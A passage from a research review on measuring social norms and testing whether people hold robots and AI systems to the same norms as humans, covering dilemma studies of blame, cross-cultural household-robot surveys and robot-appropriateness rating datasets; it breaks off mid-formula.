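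Researchers can use a grid like this to separate three influences on the ratings. Some behaviours are more acceptable than others wherever they occur, which Price and Bouffard called behavioural appropriateness. Some situations allow more behaviours than others, which they called situational constraint. The third influence is the particular combination of behaviour and situation. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 9, that people rate laughing 9 at a party and 1 at a funeral, and crying 2 at a party and 8 at a funeral. Laughing and crying both average 5, while the party averages 5.5 and the funeral 4.5. These averages are nearly useless because the ratings depend almost entirely on the combination.

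In the real grid, all three influences accounted for substantial shares of the variation in ratings. This makes an inventory of norms somewhat easier to build than the generation studies suggest. Because some behaviours are generally acceptable and some places generally strict, a designer can roughly guess the rating of a cell that nobody has rated. Price (1974), in *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, also found that the situations and behaviours in ratings of this kind each fell into four groups, and that certain groups of behaviour were appropriate only in certain groups of situations.

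A grid also covers combinations that people would never think of in a generation task, and its fixed layout makes it easy to give the same questions to another sample or, more recently, to language models. But the researchers have to choose all the behaviours, so they can miss a norm, and the number of cells grows quickly. A ward inventory with 40 situations and 100 actions would need 4,000 judgements. "Appropriate" is also weaker than a norm, since it covers things that nobody demands, such as eating ice cream at the beach. A high rating could therefore mean that a behaviour is prescribed or merely permitted, and researchers could tell which only by also asking how strongly people demand it.

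### Paying people to match one another

All of these methods leave some doubt about whether people are giving their own opinion or what they believe others think. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) found a way to measure what people believe others think. Participants read about a situation and rate the possible actions on a scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating in their group. A participant who wants the bonus therefore has to predict the others' ratings, and the others are trying to do the same.

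Suppose that ten nurses consider an assistant who enters a sleeping patient's room at night without knocking. One of them thinks this is somewhat appropriate, since a knock would wake the patient. But the ward has always insisted on knocking, and she believes there is an 80% chance that "somewhat inappropriate" will be the most common rating and only a 15% chance that her own view will be. With a bonus of $5, giving her own view would earn her 0.15 × $5 = $0.75 on average. Choosing "somewhat inappropriate" would earn her 0.80 × $5 = $4, so she chooses that. If most of her colleagues reason in the same way, the results might look like this:

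| Rating of entering without knocking | Own opinion (no bonus) | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 0 | 1 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 3 | 8 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 6 | 1 |
| Very appropriate | 1 | 0 |

In an opinion survey, seven out of ten nurses would say they accept silent entry, but the game would show a norm against it. Both results are correct, because the survey measures the nurses' own views and the game measures something close to Bicchieri's normative expectation. The norm exists even though most of the nurses don't privately support it. This is pluralistic ignorance, and a researcher who used only one of the two methods would miss it.

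The game's own weakness is that the bonus rewards people for matching each other, whatever they match on. If everyone expects the others to pick the answer in the hospital's handbook, they will pick it too, even if no one on the ward follows the handbook or cares about it. The method works when a shared norm is the most obvious thing for people to agree on. There may be no shared norm yet for a new kind of worker such as a robot, so players might settle on the rule for human assistants, or on something they remember from films, because they expect others to think of it too.

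### From people in scenes to robots

The participants in the scene studies were online workers rather than nurses or patients, so their answers might not match the norms of a particular ward. Researchers can deal with this by repeating the tasks on the ward. Malle and colleagues also recommend reading hospital manuals and nursing training materials and interviewing the people concerned.

A larger problem is that the scene studies were about humans. Participants imagined themselves as a farm worker or a visitor to a library, and their answers reflect human bodies and purposes. One action they typed was putting on sunscreen, which no robot needs to do. Other norms, such as keeping quiet in a library, could also apply to a robot, but the studies did not test this.

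Using the results for robots therefore depends on the transfer assumption that a norm people hold for a human in a role also holds for a robot in that role. Malle and colleagues assume this when they conclude that people entering a place would immediately think of its prescriptions and impose them on the robot. An official at DARPA, the American defence research agency that helped to fund the work, said more bluntly that future robots and digital assistants would have to "obey the same norms we do" (DARPA, 2017). This may be true of many norms, but the pictures and reaction times can't confirm it because none of the questions mentioned a robot. The tasks also couldn't have revealed norms that apply only to machines, such as whether a robot's camera may be on in a patient's room, because participants were imagining themselves there.

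## Whether norms for humans carry over to robots

To test whether human norms carry over to robots, researchers have to ask the same question about a human and a robot in otherwise identical situations. They usually show each participant only one version, so that people can't adjust their answer about the robot to fit what they just said about the human.

Researchers also have to ask people about the norm itself, because blame is only indirect evidence of one. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, point out that blame also depends on whether the agent acted intentionally, could have prevented the outcome and had good reasons. Much of the evidence is nevertheless about blame, and most of it comes from life-and-death dilemmas, which differ greatly from everyday situations such as knocking on doors.

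### The runaway train in the coal mine

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported the first comparison of people's moral judgments about humans and robots, from two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They adapted the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several. In their version, a repairman or an advanced repair robot is inspecting the rails in a coal mine and sees a train that has lost its brakes with four miners on board. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. The repairman or robot can switch it onto a side rail, where it will slow down but kill a miner who is working there and can't hear it coming.

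The researchers asked people whether diverting the train was permissible, whether the agent's actual decision was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved. They concluded that people expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one miner to save four, and blamed the robot more when it refused. Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* gives the main results of the second experiment.

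| Agent and decision | Called it wrong | Average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human diverts the train | 49% | 60 |
| Human does nothing | 15% | 12 |
| Robot diverts the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

People blamed the robot more than twice as much as the human for doing nothing. They still blamed the robot more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, so they had not simply decided that robots must make the sacrifice. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a three-study follow-up that also examined the robot's appearance, Malle and Scheutz make the stronger claim that people blame robots more for inaction than for action. The 2015 averages don't fit that claim. The narrower result that recurs in later studies of the mine scenario is that a robot gets more blame than a human for refusing to act.

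The evidence for different norms was weaker from the start. When Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the permissibility answers of 127 people from the first experiment, they found that 73.5% thought the robot was permitted to divert the train, compared with 65.4% for the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The question was also about permission, and people who think a robot may divert the train don't necessarily think it must. The wrongness answers in the table differ sharply between the agents, but participants gave them after learning what the agent had done, so they are less direct evidence of what people demand in advance.

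Scheutz and Malle then tested whether the pattern depended on the story. In the new story, the train slows down because it hits the single miner, so his death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Among 199 participants, 36% thought it wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it wrong not to. Average blame was 41.6 for diverting and 21.5 for doing nothing. Neither the judgments of wrongness nor the blame differed between the human and the robot, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference.

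Scheutz and Malle suggest that the 2015 story may have been ambiguous. Participants may have thought that the human was using the miner's death as a means, but that the robot was only causing it as a side effect. If so, people were applying the same norm to what they took to be two different acts. Unlike the old story, the new one described miners who "can be saved", and this change in wording could also explain the new result.

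Participants in this study then judged the other agent in the same situation, and the order affected their answers. Of those who judged the human first, 14% said the human was wrong to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had already judged a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle speculate that people expect machines to be passive and want humans to do better. Asking the same people about a nurse and then a robot nurse may therefore produce different answers from asking two separate groups.

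### Asking what the agent should do

Three studies in *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, came closer to measuring the norm itself. The studies used a story based on a film in which commanders approve a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide attack, and a child then walks into the blast zone. The agent was a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system without a body, and it either launched the strike or cancelled it.

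In the first study, with 720 participants, people blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling and less for launching. Malle and colleagues suggested that people might think either that a human has a stronger duty to launch or that the duty is the same but humans and machines have different excuses for their decisions. In the next two studies, the researchers therefore asked participants what the agent should do before telling them what it did. Support for launching was almost identical for the three agents, at 83.0% for the pilot, 80.0% for the drone and 83.1% for the AI. However, the difference in blame appeared again between the pilot and the AI.

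These results make it risky to infer a norm from blame. When the researchers asked about the duty directly, people said all three agents had the same one. Blame alone would have suggested that robots have the stronger duty in the mine, where the robot got more blame than the human for refusing to act, and that humans have the stronger duty in the missile case, where the human got more blame for refusing.

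Komatsu and colleagues took both measures in Japan and the United States. Their first experiment used the mine story with 503 Japanese participants. In the second, which was meant to pose a harder choice, the agent could stop the train by opening a chute and dropping coal onto the track, but this would also send a worker to his death. After exclusions, the second experiment had 712 participants in Japan and 422 in the United States. The table shows the share who thought the sacrifice was permissible in each experiment and in the reanalysed American data from 2015.

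| Sample and story | Human may do it | Robot may do it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, switch (2015) | 65.4% | 73.5% |
| Japan, switch | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| United States, chute | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Japan, chute | 39.7% | 50.6% |

Japanese participants were about ten percentage points more willing to permit the sacrifice when the agent was a robot, and the difference was significant both times. Americans made no reliable distinction. Komatsu and colleagues also cite unpublished replications of the 2015 study by Scheutz and Malle, in which Americans applied the same norms to humans and robots.

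Before the experiments, Komatsu and colleagues predicted a difference only in Japan. People there tend to keep the same relationships throughout their lives, which may make sacrificing someone less acceptable, and a robot has no such relationships to damage. The second experiment fits this prediction. But its Japanese participants were students whose average age was 21, while the Americans were online workers who averaged about 37, so age or education could also explain the difference between the countries.

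Blame followed a more uniform pattern. In the chute story, people blamed the human and the robot nearly equally for opening the chute (41.2 for the human, 42.4 for the robot), but blamed the robot more for leaving it closed (14.3 for the human, 23.7 for the robot). This difference did not vary significantly by country, although it was not significant in the American sample alone. Scheutz and Malle found a similar pattern across a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, but the average effect was small.

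Komatsu and colleagues also looked only at participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had left it closed. In both countries, these participants gave the robot almost 17 points more blame than the human. The researchers reason that for this group, doing nothing broke a norm. But the participants had said only that the agent may open the chute, so the result doesn't show that the robot broke any norm they held.

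These studies suggest that Americans hold robots and humans to similar norms in such dilemmas but blame them differently. The Japanese results are an exception, and they suggest that assuming human norms carry over to robots may be safer in some communities than in others. As in the norm detection task, yes-or-no answers also can't show whether people demand an action more strongly of one agent than of the other.

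### What else goes into blame

If people hold two agents to the same norm but blame them differently, something else must explain the difference, and it may be the agents' roles. In the third missile study by Malle and colleagues, the pilot contacted the commanders, who gave him full authority to decide. People had blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but the gap for this pilot was only 8.5 points. The researchers also stopped calling the drone "autonomous" after its first mention, and people's blame for it no longer differed significantly from their blame for the pilot.

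Malle and colleagues infer that people see a human soldier as part of a chain of command, which excuses him for carrying out an approved strike and counts against him if he cancels it. They also infer that people see a machine as more independent unless told otherwise. The evidence is tentative, since the change in the pilot's blame fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In a hospital, staff may likewise blame the nurse-assistant robot less for following a bad order if they think of it as acting under a particular nurse's orders than if they think it decides for itself.

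Blame also depends on the kind of mind people think the agent has. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports an experiment in which people judged machines more like humans when they thought the machines had more agency, meaning the ability to plan and act. Thinking the machines were more able to feel did not have this effect. In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human*, Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) varied the background stories of robots and humans who did something wrong. Participants credited robots with more moral knowledge when the story described the robots as having emotional capacities. Both experiments kept the norm the same and changed only what people believed about the agent.

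Some people refuse to blame robots at all. When participants in the mine studies explained their answers, some wrote that a robot has no moral compass or that the blame belongs to its programmers. In the Japanese switch experiment, 7.1% of those who read about a robot objected in this way when explaining what it was permitted to do, and 15.4% when explaining how much blame it deserved. In the chute experiment, fewer than 5% objected to the question about permission and 18.2% to the one about blame. Nearly everyone was therefore willing to apply a norm to the robot, including many who thought that blaming it made no sense.

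The researchers dropped these objectors before comparing the two agents. In the first missile study, they excluded 29% of the people who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Malle and colleagues note that most of these people gave the machine little or no blame, so including them would lower its average blame without removing the difference between launching and cancelling. The exclusions make sense for studying how people judge a robot they accept as a moral agent, but the results describe only those people, who were about half of the sample in the drone's case.

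*An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* cites a study in which a robot explained a version of the trolley problem and the choice it had made. Participants who didn't already know the problem blamed the robot more if it seemed uncertain. However, Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, found that giving people different explanations for a robot's ambiguous behaviour had only a limited effect on how responsible they held it.

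Studies of blame disagree. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for an accident than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it. Part of the disagreement may arise because studies ask different questions. Malle (2021) points out that research on "moral judgment" uses very different measures, and that "responsible" can mean having caused something, having a duty or deserving blame. A car could therefore be responsible for a crash in the sense of causing it without deserving blame.

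In some studies the difference disappears. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave participants stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, in which a human or a machine either followed or broke a norm. People put more blame on agents that broke the norm, and the effect was the same size for humans and machines. In a further study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine. So if a nurse and a robot together give a patient the wrong medicine, how much people blame the robot will depend partly on how much they blame the nurse.

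Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see the machines as autonomous. That is plausible, but comparing blame can't prove whether the norms are the same or different. People might demand more of a robot but also excuse it more readily, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving blame equal. Researchers can rule this out only by asking about the norm separately, as Komatsu and colleagues did.

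### Decisions that people may not want a machine to make

Other groups have found differences that are harder to attribute to blame alone. In the third experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people considered it less permissible for an AI than for a human to sacrifice one person in the trolley problem, according to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*. This is the reverse of the 2015 result. People also blamed the AI more, but rated the two agents' decisions as equally wrong. In the footbridge version, in which the agent pushes someone off a bridge to stop the trolley, people's ratings of permissibility and blame did not differ between the agents either. The reversal is probably not due to the agent being an AI instead of a robot, because people in the missile study treated the AI and the autonomous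 drone alike.

Rescue cases also suggest that people want machines to consider more than the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which the rescuer had to save someone. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved the two people who had caused the accident. When the victims were equally culpable, the preference reversed. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reviews this research and adds that people did not judge a human lifeguard more harshly for choosing one way or the other. In this report's terms, people gave the human permission to make either choice but applied something closer to a prescription to the robot.

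The same review describes findings that apply more directly to hospitals. People accepted a human's decision to give a patient medication by force, but not a machine's, even when the reasons and the outcome were identical. They accepted both human and robot nurses disobeying an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. A designer who assumed that people accept the same actions from a robot as from a human nurse would therefore be wrong about forced medication.

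One possible explanation is that people have a separate norm about who should make such decisions. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found in nine studies that people don't want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. This doesn't contradict the mine studies, in which participants judged what a robot already at the switch may do. The same person could think that no robot should be in charge of the switch, but that a robot in charge of it should save the four miners.

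*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* argues that a general aversion can't be the whole explanation, because people would then object equally to every decision a machine makes. The case of the disobedient nurse shows that they don't. People may object to a machine overriding a patient's wishes but not to one protecting them. If that's right, the transfer assumption is likely to fail for norms that give a human discretion over somebody else's body or life. Most of what an assistant does on a ward, such as keeping quiet or waiting at a door, involves no such discretion.

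### Colleagues, teachers and romantic partners

Away from emergencies, the best direct comparison concerns relationships. The group that called for a research programme on the norms between humans and AI systems has published some first results. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, surveyed 432 American adults about seven relationships:

- fellow workers
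- a supervisor and an assistant
- a teacher and a student
- a mental health provider and a patient
- a customer and a seller
- close friends
- long-term romantic partners

Some participants read about two humans in these relationships, and others read about a human and a superintelligent AI ten years in the future. They rated how far each party should, or should not, follow four kinds of norm: care (supporting someone without expecting anything back), hierarchy (one party having authority over the other), transaction (exchanging benefits) and mating (romantic and sexual behaviour). The survey avoids the main problem with the dilemma studies because it asked what the parties should do, not how much blame they deserve.

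People strongly endorsed some norms of care and mating between two humans, such as romantic partners or close friends, but often rejected the same norms when one party was an AI. Reinecke and colleagues had wondered whether people would expect care only from the AI to the human. Participants rated each party separately, so the data could be used to test this, but the short report doesn't break the ratings down by party.

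Participants also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship. For example, they thought a human student should have the same authority as an AI teacher. This could matter even for a hospital robot that ranks below the staff. A nurse can tell a patient to stay in bed and expect to be obeyed. If these results extend to robots, patients may not think the robot is entitled to give the same instruction.

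Each kind of norm carried over only partly, as did the norms for each relationship. Reinecke and colleagues compared the ratings for humans and AI using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two groups in the share of people who answered at or below any given point on the scale. It is 0 if the two sets of ratings match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap. The statistic was only 0.08 for romantic behaviour between teacher and student, because people thought such behaviour inappropriate whether or not the teacher was an AI. People distinguished most strongly between humans and AI in romantic partnerships, but even there the statistic for norms of exchange was just 0.15. Neither difference was statistically significant.

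This is a short preliminary report, and those two statistics are among the few numbers it contains. The AI in the survey was also imaginary, superintelligent and not described as having a body. People may insist on human authority over a superintelligence because it frightens them, but not over a robot that carries trays. The survey did measure people's fears about AI taking on social roles, so a fuller analysis might show whether fear explains the result. For now, the survey is good evidence that people don't apply all human norms to an artificial partner, but only weak evidence about which ones they would apply to a robot.

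The survey also deals with relationships in general, not with particular acts. Banks and Koban had data that could have filled part of this gap. They filmed a humanoid robot and a woman responding to the same dilemmas, some of them ordinary, such as whether to use leaked answers to a test at work or obey a police officer who calls them back from an empty road. Each of the 348 participants saw only one of the two agents. But the researchers were studying how people explain behaviour in general, so they pooled the answers about the robot and the woman instead of comparing them.

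### Preschoolers and the queue-jumping robot

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, compared how five- and six-year-olds at a kindergarten in Changsha, China, reacted to humans and robots that broke everyday rules. They drew on a distinction in developmental psychology between conventions, such as queueing, which depend on agreement, and moral norms, such as not hurting people, which don't. They expected children to apply conventions equally to humans and robots, because anyone who can follow a procedure can queue, but to favour humans in moral cases, because children may think that only humans can suffer.

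In the first study, 36 children heard about humans and robots that followed or broke conventions, for example by waiting in line or pushing in. The children then saw pictures of a vehicle heading towards one or more of these characters, with others on a side road, and decided whether to divert it. They rated how appropriate their decision was on a seven-point scale of faces. The second study repeated this with 38 other children, but the characters behaved morally or immorally, for example by protecting someone or throwing things to injure people.

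In the first study, the characters' past behaviour mattered far more than whether they were human or robot. Children nearly always diverted the vehicle to save rule-followers of either kind, and almost never saved rule-breakers of either kind if that meant sacrificing a rule-follower. Their ratings did not differ significantly between humans and robots. In the moral study, ratings for saving well-behaved humans and robots were also similar, but children thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot. Averaged over the two kinds of character they could sacrifice, these ratings were about 2.1 for the human and 1.8 for the robot, so children considered neither very appropriate.

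The contrast between conventions and morality is only suggestive, because the difference was not statistically significant when Zeng and colleagues compared the two studies directly (p = 0.08). One analysis also indicated that children intervened more often for humans than for robots, but a second statistical model did not reproduce this result, so the researchers advise caution about it.

The study also indirectly tests whether children apply the norm of queueing to robots. Pushing in reduced the children's protection of a robot about as much as their protection of a human, which suggests that they held the behaviour against the robot. But the experimenters had first explained which behaviours follow social rules and which break them, and only children who rated the characters accordingly went on to the main task. The children may therefore have been applying a rule they had just learned.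 To find out whether children think a robot should queue, researchers would have to ask them before explaining the rules.

Adults might also respond differently to the same pictures. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* reports three studies with 415 children and one with 156 adults. Children tended to believe that a humanoid robot has a mental life and that how people treat it matters morally. Older children believed this less, and adults overwhelmingly denied it. These beliefs concern what people owe the robot, so an adult who wouldn't divert a vehicle to save any robot could still object when a robot pushes in front of her at the pharmacy.

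## Asking people what a robot should do

Researchers can avoid the transfer assumption by asking people directly what a robot should do. Li and colleagues did this in 2019, asking participants in the United States and China about household robots. Later projects have collected thousands of ratings of robot actions in simulated rooms and written scenes. People often disagree in all of these studies, and a designer needs to know whether their answers still amount to a norm or only a range of preferences.

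### Fifteen household dilemmas

Li and colleagues started from ten general norms, which they based on earlier research about household robots and on writing about ethics. A later project, RobotValues, reused the list.

| Norm | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Safety | Protect people from danger |
| Consideration | Take people's feelings into account |
| Privacy | Protect people's privacy |
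| Security | Keep sensitive information secure |
| Efficiency | Finish its task efficiently |
| Compliance | Obey social rules |
| Command | Follow its owner's orders |
| Accommodation | Adjust to what people are doing |
| Honesty | Tell the truth |
| Loyalty | Serve its owner's interests |

Most of these norms are values, and the specific actions appear in the scenarios. Li and colleagues wrote 15 scenarios in which two or three of the ten norms conflict, with 39 possible actions in total. Participants rated how much they agreed that the robot should take each action, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). They rated each action separately, so they could agree with several or with none.

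Every participant read all 15 scenarios, but some details varied at random. Each scenario had between one and eight versions. By comparing people who read different versions, the researchers could tell whether a detail affected what people wanted the robot to do.

The researchers recruited the American participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and the Chinese participants on Wjx, a similar platform. They paid each participant a dollar for a 15-minute survey. They had the survey translated into Chinese and back into English to check that the two versions matched. They dropped people who didn't finish, answered too quickly or failed an attention check, which left 301 of 481 Americans and 435 of 648 Chinese participants.

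### The guest with an allergy

In one scenario, the owner hosts a dinner at home. The robot overhears a conversation and works out that a guest may be allergic to something in the next dish. The versions differed in whether the owner or the robot was serving, whether the guests were friends or family, and whether the allergy was slight or severe. Participants rated three actions, each representing one norm.

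| Action | Norm | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt and tell everyone | Safety | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| Quietly tell only the owner | Consideration | rated highest | rated highest |
| Do nothing, out of table manners | Compliance | 1.66 | 4.21 |

Among the actions Li and colleagues compare between the two countries, ratings differed most for doing nothing. The participant's country accounted for 39% of the variation in ratings of doing nothing, but 10% or less for every other action.

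Li and colleagues suggest that the two countries' ratings differ because food allergies are less common in Asian countries and people there take them less seriously. If so, the difference need not mean that Chinese participants have a stronger norm against interrupting a dinner. Participants in both countries could agree that a robot should speak up when a guest is in danger and otherwise let people talk, and still give different ratings because they disagree about how dangerous an allergic reaction is. Those who think it can kill would reject doing nothing, while those who think of it as a rash would find silence acceptable.

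The two explanations have different consequences for a designer. If the designer recorded that table manners come before safety in China, the robot might keep quiet about broken glass in the soup, even though any host would want to know about it. If the disagreement is about allergies, the robot only needs correct medical information and the norm that both groups share.

The survey could have helped decide between these explanations, because the allergy was severe in some versions. If beliefs about danger caused the gap, it should be smaller in those versions, but Li and colleagues don't report this comparison. People could still disagree about how dangerous a "severe" allergy is, so a better test would state the consequence, for example that the guest will have trouble breathing within minutes.

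The two groups may also have used the scale differently. Li and colleagues report averages from both countries for ten actions, and for seven of them the Chinese average is closer to the midpoint of 4. A habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would raise a very low rating such as 1.66. But it wouldn't change the order of the actions, so it doesn't explain why Americans preferred interrupting to doing nothing while Chinese participants preferred the reverse.

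The averages also don't show how much people within each country disagreed. The standard deviation for doing nothing, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was 0.98 among Americans and 1.87 among Chinese participants. It would have been 2.0 if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points. Americans therefore largely agreed that the robot must not keep silent, whereas the Chinese average of 4.21 combines very different opinions.

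### The bathroom, the outfit and other cases

In another scenario, the owner is in the bathroom when a fire breaks out or a pipe bursts. Americans agreed more than Chinese participants that the robot should barge in (5.35 vs. 4.56) and less that it should knock first (4.32 vs. 4.79). Li and colleagues conclude that Americans preferred barging in and Chinese participants preferred knocking, although the two Chinese averages are only 0.23 apart. People were more willing to let the robot barge in for a fire than for a burst pipe. Differences in perceived danger therefore affected ratings here, which makes it more plausible that they did so in the allergy scenario too.

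In the outfit scenario, someone asks the robot what it thinks of their clothes. Americans preferred an honest judgment (5.40) to a tactful remark (3.94), while Chinese participants slightly preferred tact (5.14) to honesty (4.69). The Chinese participants' answers depended on who was asking.

| Person asking (Chinese participants) | Honest judgment | Tactful remark |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | 4.16 | 5.40 |
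| The owner's friend | 4.20 | 5.63 |
| A stranger | 5.61 | 4.47 |

Chinese participants, like Americans, preferred honesty with strangers. The relationship did not significantly affect the Americans' answers. A norm inventory that recorded "be tactful in China" without specifying the relationship would therefore be wrong for strangers.

The differences were smaller in the remaining published scenarios. When a person walked towards the robot on the wrong side of a hallway, both groups wanted the robot to give way. Chinese participants were less opposed to the robot staying on its own side (3.34, compared with 2.65), but on average they still disagreed. When the robot was ordering groceries and didn't know how the owner wanted to pay, both groups preferred it to ask. Chinese participants were more willing to let it look up earlier purchases (4.47, compared with 3.72).

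In the last case, the robot has witnessed an accident and an investigator wants its evidence. Across the two countries combined, participants gave the highest rating to providing evidence only if the owner says so (5.40). Always telling the truth came second (4.71), and providing only evidence that favours the owner came last (3.95).

Li and colleagues relate these results to research that classifies cultures as "tight" or "loose", where tight cultures have strict norms and punish violations strongly. They recommend that robots for Chinese users give social rules more weight, at least in bathrooms and hallways. The hallway result supports this only weakly, because Chinese participants also wanted the robot to give way.

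They also suggest that Americans see the robot as a machine that should follow fixed rules and its owner's commands, and say that Americans gave higher ratings to actions such as always telling the truth. The claim about ratings can't be correct for the accident. Americans' average rating for always telling the truth was 3.99 when the owner was responsible and 4.70 when the owner was not, both below the overall average of 4.71. Chinese participants must therefore have agreed with it at least as much as Americans did.

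### What the survey can't settle

Li and colleagues assumed that each action expresses one norm, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Quietly telling the owner about the allergy respects people's feelings, but it also protects the guest, since the owner can take the dish away. Its high rating therefore doesn't show that people put consideration above safety. Li and colleagues note that knocking in an emergency could express either respect for privacy or obedience to a social rule. In the hallway scenario, two of the actions are the same movement to the left, described once as keeping the person safe and once as adjusting to the person's behaviour.

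Because of limited space, the paper covers only the six of the 15 scenarios that Li and colleagues considered most informative. If they considered large differences between the countries informative, the selection exaggerates how much Americans and Chinese people differ. Some of the apparent cultural differences could also be due to age or sex, since the American participants averaged 40.6 years of age and were about half men, while the Chinese participants averaged 30.9 and were only 36% men.

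Nobody rated a human in the same situations, so the survey can't show whether people would want a human housekeeper to knock during a fire as much as they want a robot to.

Nationality may also be the wrong way to divide people. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites a study by Marchesi and colleagues in which individuals' cultural values were a better predictor than their nationality of how far they included robots socially. To study such differences, researchers need many ratings of the same actions, and they need to be able to tell the raters apart.

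### Rating a robot's chores

*Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2022) introduced MANNERS-DB, a dataset of ratings of how appropriate a robot's actions would be in a simulated living room. A program generated 1,000 pictures of the room, randomly varying how many adults, children and animals were there, where they stood, which way they faced and whether music was playing. A circle or an arrow in each picture showed where the robot would work. For each picture, about 15 people rated eight actions, such as vacuuming, carrying drinks or starting a conversation, from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"), and explained their ratings in their own words. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 750 pictures and 11,050 sets of ratings.

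The design resembles Price and Bouffard's grid of behaviours and situations, but the situations differ in small ways that a robot could detect with its sensors. People considered most actions more appropriate when the robot was further from a group. Distance mattered most for vacuuming, mopping and carrying large objects, which Tjomsland and colleagues call intrusive. The exception was starting a conversation, which people found more appropriate when the robot was close and when it and the nearest person faced each other.

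Raters scored conversation highest when the robot was within the intimate zone, the distance at which people embrace. This surprised Tjomsland and colleagues, because earlier research had found that people want an unfamiliar robot to stay further away. A possible reason is that the raters were looking at a picture of a robot near a cartoon figure, and they might have felt differently with a robot right in front of them.

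The ratings come from a single living room. In *Mind the Context*, the same group (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) adds ratings from five office spaces, including a hallway and a meeting room, and argues that similar arrangements of people call for different actions in different places. A crowded living room may mean a party, where a robot could serve food or start a conversation, while a crowded office may mean a meeting, where doing either would disturb people. A robot that measured only how far away people were standing would treat the two alike.

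### How much the raters agreed

Tjomsland and colleagues describe agreement among their raters as high, but it varied greatly between actions. They used the intraclass correlation, which compares how much ratings differ from picture to picture with how much people differ about the same picture:

ICC = V_pictures / (V_pictures + V_people)

V_pictures is the variation between pictures, and V_people is the variation between people who rated the same picture. The result is close to 1 if everyone gives the same rating to any one picture but ratings differ from picture to picture. For single raters, it ranged from 0.04 for carrying drinks to 0.34 for mopping.

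Tjomsland and colleagues suggest that carrying drinks is less intrusive and its appropriateness more ambiguous. However, the ICC can also be low when people agree. In an invented example, suppose nearly everyone thinks a robot may carry drinks in any of the pictures. V_pictures might then be 0.03 and V_people 0.6, giving an ICC of 0.03 / 0.63 = 0.05. For mopping, V_pictures might be 0.6 and V_people 1.2, giving 0.6 / 1.8 = 0.33. People in this example disagree twice as much about mopping, yet mopping has the higher ICC because it matters much more where the robot mops than where it carries drinks. A low ICC may therefore mean that an action is acceptable almost everywhere, so researchers also need to check how much people's ratings of the same picture differ.

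Averaging over all the raters of a picture gives a much more stable result, with an ICC of 0.86 for mopping, so another group of similar raters would probably produce similar averages. This is useful for training a robot to predict them. But an average can be stable even if people disagree, as long as each new group disagrees in the same way. For example, if half of a household always wants the robot to serve food at parties and the other half never does, the stable average will fall between the two preferences and match neither.

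### Predicting the individual

Doğan and colleagues therefore looked for the pictures that people disagreed about. They used a larger set, MannersDB+, which has three kinds of robot and 1,000 pictures of each. A program sorted the pictures into two groups by how much each picture's ratings varied. This sorting is uncertain because each picture has only about three sets of ratings, and three people can easily agree or disagree by chance.

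Doğan and colleagues then gave a model the raters' explanations, for example that a child was near the robot or that the people were busy. Its predictions correlated at 0.52 with people's ratings, compared with 0.42 for an earlier model that used only what was in the picture. They interpret this as evidence that people have different priorities, such as safety or comfort. The explanations may also have partly revealed the ratings, because a rater who writes that an action is dangerous has probably given it a low score, whatever she thinks about safety in general.

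Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, avoid this problem by using only the person's other ratings. Their method comes from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films to people based on what they and others have liked. They apply it to MannersDB+, where 444 people provided 9,238 sets of ratings, or about 21 each. (Doğan and colleagues give 9,238 as the number of people, but this appears to be a slip.) In its basic form, the model predicts a rating as:

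rating = (p₁q₁r₁ + p₂q₂r₂ + …) + b_person + b_scene + b

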